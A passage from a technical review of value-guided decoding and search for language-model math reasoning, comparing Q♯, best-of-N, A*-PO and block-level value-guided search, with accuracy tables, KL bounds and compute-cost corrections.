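The KL figures support the same conclusion. Exact guidance cannot do worse than the reference model on the KL-regularized objective, because leaving the model unchanged is always an option. But on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, Q♯'s reward of 0.784 minus 0.1 times its KL of 2.65 is 0.52, while the unguided model scores 0.69 with no penalty. By this calculation, Q♯ improves the objective only if η is below about 0.035. The calculation assumes the reported KL is the total for a whole answer, and it may understate Q♯'s performance if the sampling settings, which cut off unlikely tokens, increased the measured KL. Still,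 a likely explanation is that errors in the value model push the text away from the reference model at many tokens without making the answer more likely to be correct.

Using the same value model to choose among finished answers gives higher accuracy than using it to guide a single answer. Zhou and colleagues had the unguided model write eight answers and used the value model to pick the best. This scored 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, compared with 78.4% for a single guided answer, and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 46.7%. Picking the best of N samples has a KL of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for eight samples, so it also stays closer to the reference model than guidance does. However, it requires eight full generations instead of one. When both approaches use eight generations, they are about equal. Weighted voting over unguided answers scored 88.5% on GSM8K and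 59.2% on MATH, while plain voting over guided answers scored 88.1% and 60.1%. Combining guidance with weighted voting gave the best results, 89.2% and 60.6%.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, also found best-of-N sampling hard to beat. They calculated the highest reward possible at each level of KL divergence from the reference model, which is the reward of the optimal policy that Q♯ is designed to approximate. For a penalty weight η, the gain in reward over the reference model is η times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They rewrote this gain as a covariance that needs only samples from the reference model, so a developer can estimate the limit before training.

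They then tested two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering provocative prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every level of KL. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. This shows that common policy-gradient methods get less reward than is possible at a given KL, which is the weakness value-based methods are supposed to fix. But the experiments did not include token-by-token guidance or mathematics, so they do not show that Q♯ would come closer to the limit.

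### Training the weights with the same identity

Brantley and colleagues offer another way to improve on PPO and GRPO. Their method, A\*-PO, trains the language model's weights with the value identity behind Q♯. It does without PPO's critic, and at each pass it needs only one new answer per question, whereas GRPO needs several. After training on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 performed as follows on 500 test problems:

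| Method | Training time (hours) | KL from reference model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 62.8 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| A\*-PO | 11.0 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

With smaller models the accuracies were about equal, but A\*-PO was still the fastest and had the lowest KL. On long competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% after A\*-PO and 21.5% after PPO, up from 15.2%, and training took 49 hours with A\*-PO and 88 with PPO. In practice A\*-PO does not optimize a single KL-regularized objective, because it uses a penalty weight of 0.5 to estimate the values and 0.001 to train the policy. Its guarantee avoids the vocabulary-size factor that makes the Q♯ bound so large, because A\*-PO compares whole answers, whose rewards are known, and does not have to predict a value for every possible token.

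The 13-point gain on MATH is much larger than Q♯'s 2.8, but the two methods started from very different models. Brantley and colleagues trained a base model with no earlier instruction tuning, which usually leaves more room for improvement, while Q♯ guided Llama models that Meta had already post-trained. The KL figures may not be comparable either, since 0.078 could be an average per token. Neither paper includes a fair test, which would apply guidance and weight training to the same model with the same questions and the same total computation, counting the computation that guidance adds to every answer.

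## Value-guided search for long chains of reasoning

Wang and colleagues designed value-guided search for reasoning models, which generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a final answer. In their experiments, a response could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Value-guided search uses its value model about three times per response, while Q♯ uses its own at every token, so errors in Q♯'s value model can affect thousands of choices in one response.

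Earlier attempts to guide mathematical reasoning mostly used process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Training one requires a definition of a step and a label for every step, both hard to get for long reasoning. Researchers often treat each new line as a step, but DeepSeek's models break lines in the middle of a thought, and a typical response contains hundreds of line breaks. The labels come from human experts, a language model acting as judge, or repeated completions. In the last method, a model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the share of correct completions becomes that step's label. With 300 steps and eight completions from each, labeling a single solution would take 2,400 completions.

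### Training a value model without steps

Wang and colleagues cut solutions at random positions instead. They started from OpenR1-Math, a public collection of 94,000 problems, and removed those whose answers a program could not check reliably, which left about 50,000. Four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, together generated 14 roll-ins per problem. The researchers cut each roll-in at four random points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a completion from each cut. A program labeled each of the 56 completions as correct, incorrect or unfinished, meaning it hit the length limit. The researchers then dropped the problems with no correct completion, about 10% of the total. The resulting dataset, OpenR1-VM, has 2.5 million examples from 45,000 problems.

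As in Q♯, a single model writes all the completions so that the value model has a fixed target to predict. The roll-ins come from four models so that the value model is trained on varied partial answers. Q♯ takes a second round of roll-ins from the guided model, but value-guided search has no such round, so none of its training data is collected specifically to represent the partial answers that the search will favor.

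The value model, DeepSeek-VM-1.5B, is a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a new output layer that gives a probability for each of the three labels. The probability of "correct" is the score. As in Q♯, training minimizes cross-entropy at every token of a completion, not just at the cut. The completions average nearly 5,800 tokens, so each one provides thousands of closely related training examples. Training took 24 hours on 128 H100 GPUs, not counting data generation.

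Wang and colleagues wanted more cuts early in the roll-in, where success is harder to predict, but their formula favors late cuts. It makes the probability of a cut at position i proportional to √i, so only 35% of cuts would fall in the first half, and the average cut would come 60% of the way through. The training statistics fit this formula, since completions make up only 40% of the tokens. A value model trained with earlier cuts might therefore guide the start of an answer better.

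### How the search works

Suppose the budget is eight generations. The search then keeps four partial answers and proceeds as follows:

1. From each partial answer, the language model samples two blocks of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. The value model scores each partial answer with its new block attached.
3. The search keeps the better block of each pair. If two blocks score 0.31 and 0.62, it keeps the second and discards the first.
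4. These steps repeat until all four answers are finished, which takes at most four rounds because of the length limit.
5. A majority vote among the four answers, weighted by their scores, picks the final one.

Each round samples eight blocks, so the search generates about as much text as eight independent answers. Only four answers enter the vote, but they are meant to be better. The paper's prose describes a slightly different rule, in which the search ranks all eight candidates together and keeps the top four. The two rules are the same if each search has a budget of two. For larger budgets, Wang and colleagues split the budget among several independent searches, which keeps the answers more varied.

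In an example from AIME 2024, the value model scored a flawed block of reasoning far below a correct one. In the problem, a player picks four numbers from ten and wins a prize if at least two of them match the four drawn. One block left out the 24 draws with exactly three matches and ended with a wrong total, despite noting that its cases did not add up. It scored 0.009. The other block reached the right answer by counting the losing draws and subtracting, and scored 0.996. The value model is less reliable when fluent reasoning contains an error. On another problem, a block that misread the question at the start and never recovered still scored 0.337.

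With right-or-wrong rewards, this value model learns the same quantity as Q♯'s, the chance that the reference model will finish correctly. Q♯ samples from the best policy under the KL-regularized objective, so it sometimes picks the lower-scoring continuation, while value-guided search always picks the higher-scoring one. Value-guided search has no η, and Q♯'s convergence proof does not cover it. Instead of η, the number of candidates limits how far it can depart from the language model. Choosing the better of two samples adds a KL of at most ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19, so four rounds under the pairwise rule add at most 0.77 to each answer. With blocks of 16 tokens, an answer could involve 1,024 choices, which would raise the limit to 198.

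### Blocks and the accumulation of errors

Wang and colleagues say they work in blocks because calling a value model for every token takes a lot of compute, and because an imperfect value model may cause cascading errors if it influences every token. They did not run Q♯ on these problems, but they varied the block size from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024. Blocks of 4,096 tokens did best at all three budgets they tried, and accuracy fell as blocks got smaller than that. Cascading errors could explain this. Another possible explanation is that two 16-token continuations rarely differ much in quality, so choosing between them mostly amplifies noise in the scores.

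The theory gives the cascading explanation some support. In the three-letter example of Rohatgi and colleagues, an error of ε in the values moves the output distribution away from the correct one by a distance that grows like ε√H over H choices, and in their framework a choice can be a whole block. Ignoring constants, if ε is 1%, the distance is about 2% for four blocks and 128% for 16,384 separate tokens, which exceeds the largest possible distance. This comparison assumes the value model is equally accurate in both cases.

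Errors build up because a learned value model's score for a partial answer can differ from the average of its scores for the possible continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the build-up disappears when the two are equal, even if the scores are wrong. They also construct a case in which the value model's scores lag by one token. Token-by-token guidance then has no effect, because the score never depends on the token being considered. A lag of a few tokens would hardly matter for a block of 4,096 tokens.

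Searching in blocks does not remove the risk of always taking the highest score. Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search, which keeps the best few partial answers, can fail even when the values are exact. In their example, the reference model writes a text by making random binary choices. A text that starts with 1 always earns a tiny reward, while one that starts with 0 earns 1 if its second half is all zeros and nothing otherwise. Starting with 1 earns twice as much on average, so the search discards every text that starts with 0 unless it keeps exponentially many partial answers. Sampling texts in proportion to their value would earn at least 1/3 on average.

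This is the same problem that the Q♯ paper illustrated with a two-branch tree in its argument against controlled decoding, but it is milder for mathematics. When answers are either right or wrong, the best continuation is always at least as likely to succeed as the current partial solution. A search with exact scores for every possible continuation would therefore always reach a correct answer if one exists. Value-guided search has no such guarantee because it samples only two continuations and estimates their scores.

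Value-guided search never goes back to a block it has accepted. The remedy Rohatgi and colleagues propose is to delete text and try again, which reaches the correct distribution despite moderate errors if the true reward is available for finished answers. Its running time grows at least with the square of the number of choices. That square is about 270 million for 16,384 tokens but only 16 for four blocks, so the remedy might combine well with value-guided search.

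### Results on competition mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two American high-school competitions, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). They used the 2024 and 2025 editions of each, with 30 problems per edition. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
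|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 28.2 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| Majority vote, 256 samples | 71.0 | 38.9 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 39.7 |
| Weighted vote, 256 samples | 69.6 | 45.1 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Value-guided search, budget 256 | 72.0 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 45.7 |

The average rises by 26.3 points from the top row to the bottom row. Plain voting adds 20.3 points, weighting the votes with the value model adds 3.5, and the search itself adds 2.5, or three problems out of 120. The paper's abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7% figure, but the results table and the caption of the first figure both give 256.

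The researchers chose their value-model checkpoint by its weighted-voting accuracy on AIME 2024, and they also compared block sizes and numbers of candidates there. That could have inflated the results on that contest, but the gain over plain voting is only 1 point on AIME 2024 and between 7 and 8.5 points on the other three. The number of independent searches varied with the budget, and in their comparison of settings the researchers report the number with the best average accuracy on all four contests. Tuning on the test problems in this way may have given the search a slight advantage.

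To test the value model's role in choosing blocks, the researchers picked the surviving blocks at random while keeping the rest of the procedure and the final weighted vote the same. Accuracy was lower at every budget, and mixing random and guided searches gave accuracy in between. When they returned the highest-scoring answer instead of voting, guided search had no clear benefit over scoring independent answers. Search guided by two existing process reward models, each with 7 billion parameters, averaged 40.2% and 41.6%, barely above plain voting, probably because those models were trained on much shorter solutions.

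Guided search can lose its lead over repeated sampling as budgets grow. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which used older models with 7 billion parameters, search guided by a process reward model started more than 20 points ahead of repeated sampling but was about 5 points behind at 32 samples. The decline was worse on harder problems. Wang and colleagues saw no such reversal when they compared search with voting. Their use of independent searches and a weighted vote may help prevent one, since both preserve some variety among the answers.

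Search helps larger generators less consistently. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a budget of 128, search averaged 56.4% and plain voting 50.5%. With the 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64, the averages were 61.0% and 59.6%, but on AIME 2025 search scored 59.6% and voting 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from the value model's training data. That data did include roll-ins from the 14-billion-parameter model, but the smallest model wrote every completion. The value model may therefore give a low score to a partial answer that the larger model could have completed correctly. The paper gives no weighted-voting scores for the larger models, so it is unclear how much of their gain comes from the search.

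### Comparisons with stronger models

The paper presents the 45.7% as parity with OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort, which averaged 41.0%, but the first figure uses 256 generations per problem and the second uses one. Given eight attempts, o3-mini had at least one correct answer on 70.3% of the problems, though that measure assumes someone can recognize the correct one. The 41.0% also looks low. OpenAI (2025) reported that on AIME 2024, o3-mini at low effort matched o1-mini, and at medium effort it matched the stronger o1. In Wang and colleagues' test, o3-mini at medium effort scored 49.2% on that contest, well below o1-mini's 63.3%.

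The 14-billion-parameter model similarly matches the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scoring 61.0% to its 60.8%, but again it uses 64 generations and DeepSeek-R1 uses one. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the paper's formula the smaller model needs about 24 times as many operations to match it. The smaller model's advantage is that it fits on much smaller hardware.

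These contests no longer distinguish the best models. By May 2026, frontier models had saturated the easier final-answer competitions on MathArena, an evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). MathArena had replaced the 2025 editions with the 2026 ones and added harder tests. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The value-guided search results are therefore evidence of how much a small model can gain from search on problems that no longer challenge frontier models.

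### The cost of scoring

Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model adds 0.024% to the computation needed for generation. They count two operations per parameter per token, so generating a full-length answer with the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 1.5 billion × 16,384, or 49 trillion operations. For the value model, they multiply by 4, the number of blocks, instead of 16,384, and get 12 billion.

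That counts one token per block, but the value model is a separate network and has to process every token of a block before it can score the last one. Scoring a full-length answer therefore requires processing 16,384 tokens, which takes another 49 trillion operations. Guidance roughly doubles the total for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, and adds about 21% for the 7-billion-parameter generator and 11% for the 14-billion one. These figures assume that the value model stores its computations for earlier blocks, since reprocessing them each time would take more operations.

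Running time increases proportionally much less than the number of operations, because a model has to generate tokens one at a time but can read a whole block in parallel, which uses a GPU far more efficiently. Block-level guidance also takes less compute than Q♯'s guidance, where the value model evaluates 20 candidates for every token of the answer.

The correction doesn't change the comparison with weighted voting, because weighted voting also needs the value model to read every answer. It does affect the claim that search matches the accuracy of plain voting with less computation. For the smallest generator, that claim holds only if search needs fewer than about half as many generations as plain voting. Answers averaged 11,219 tokens with search and 12,793 without, which offsets a little of the added computation. Up to half of the unguided model's answers hit the length limit, so part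 of the accuracy gain may also come from favoring answers that finish within it.

### Search after reinforcement learning

Search can also guide a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO and then guided it with the same value model. Search still beat both weighted and plain voting. The PPO-trained model did well with few samples, but its advantage over the original model shrank as the number of samples grew. On AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025, the original model overtook it at 32 samples when a problem counted as solved if any sample was correct. The researchers suggest that PPO made the answers less varied, leaving fewer different solutions to find.

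The experiment shows that PPO and guidance can work together, but not that guidance can replace PPO, because the paper does not compare the two at equal total computation. Reinforcement learning does not always cause the loss of variety. In *KARL* (2026), it improved the best result among k attempts, at every k tested, for an agent that answers questions by searching through documents. After three rounds of training on one task, the agent's best of two attempts beat the original model's best of sixteen.

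*KARL* also tests value-guided search outside mathematics. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require long searches, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 44.7% to 59.6%, and value-guided search then raised it to 70.4%. The search used 17 parallel runs with two candidates at each step, where a step was one action by the agent, such as writing a query. The value model had 4 billion parameters and learned from the trained agent's own attempts, which avoids the mismatch that may have hurt search with the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Weighted voting again worked better than plain voting or returning the highest-scoring answer. Search added 10.8 percentage points, compared with 14.9 from training, but required about 34 times as much generation for each question.

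Value-guided search can also be used during training. In *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026), the language model proposes several continuations of a partial solution, and a fixed value model scores them. A continuation found by search contributes to the training loss only if its estimated value is higher than that of the partial solution or of what the model would have written without search.
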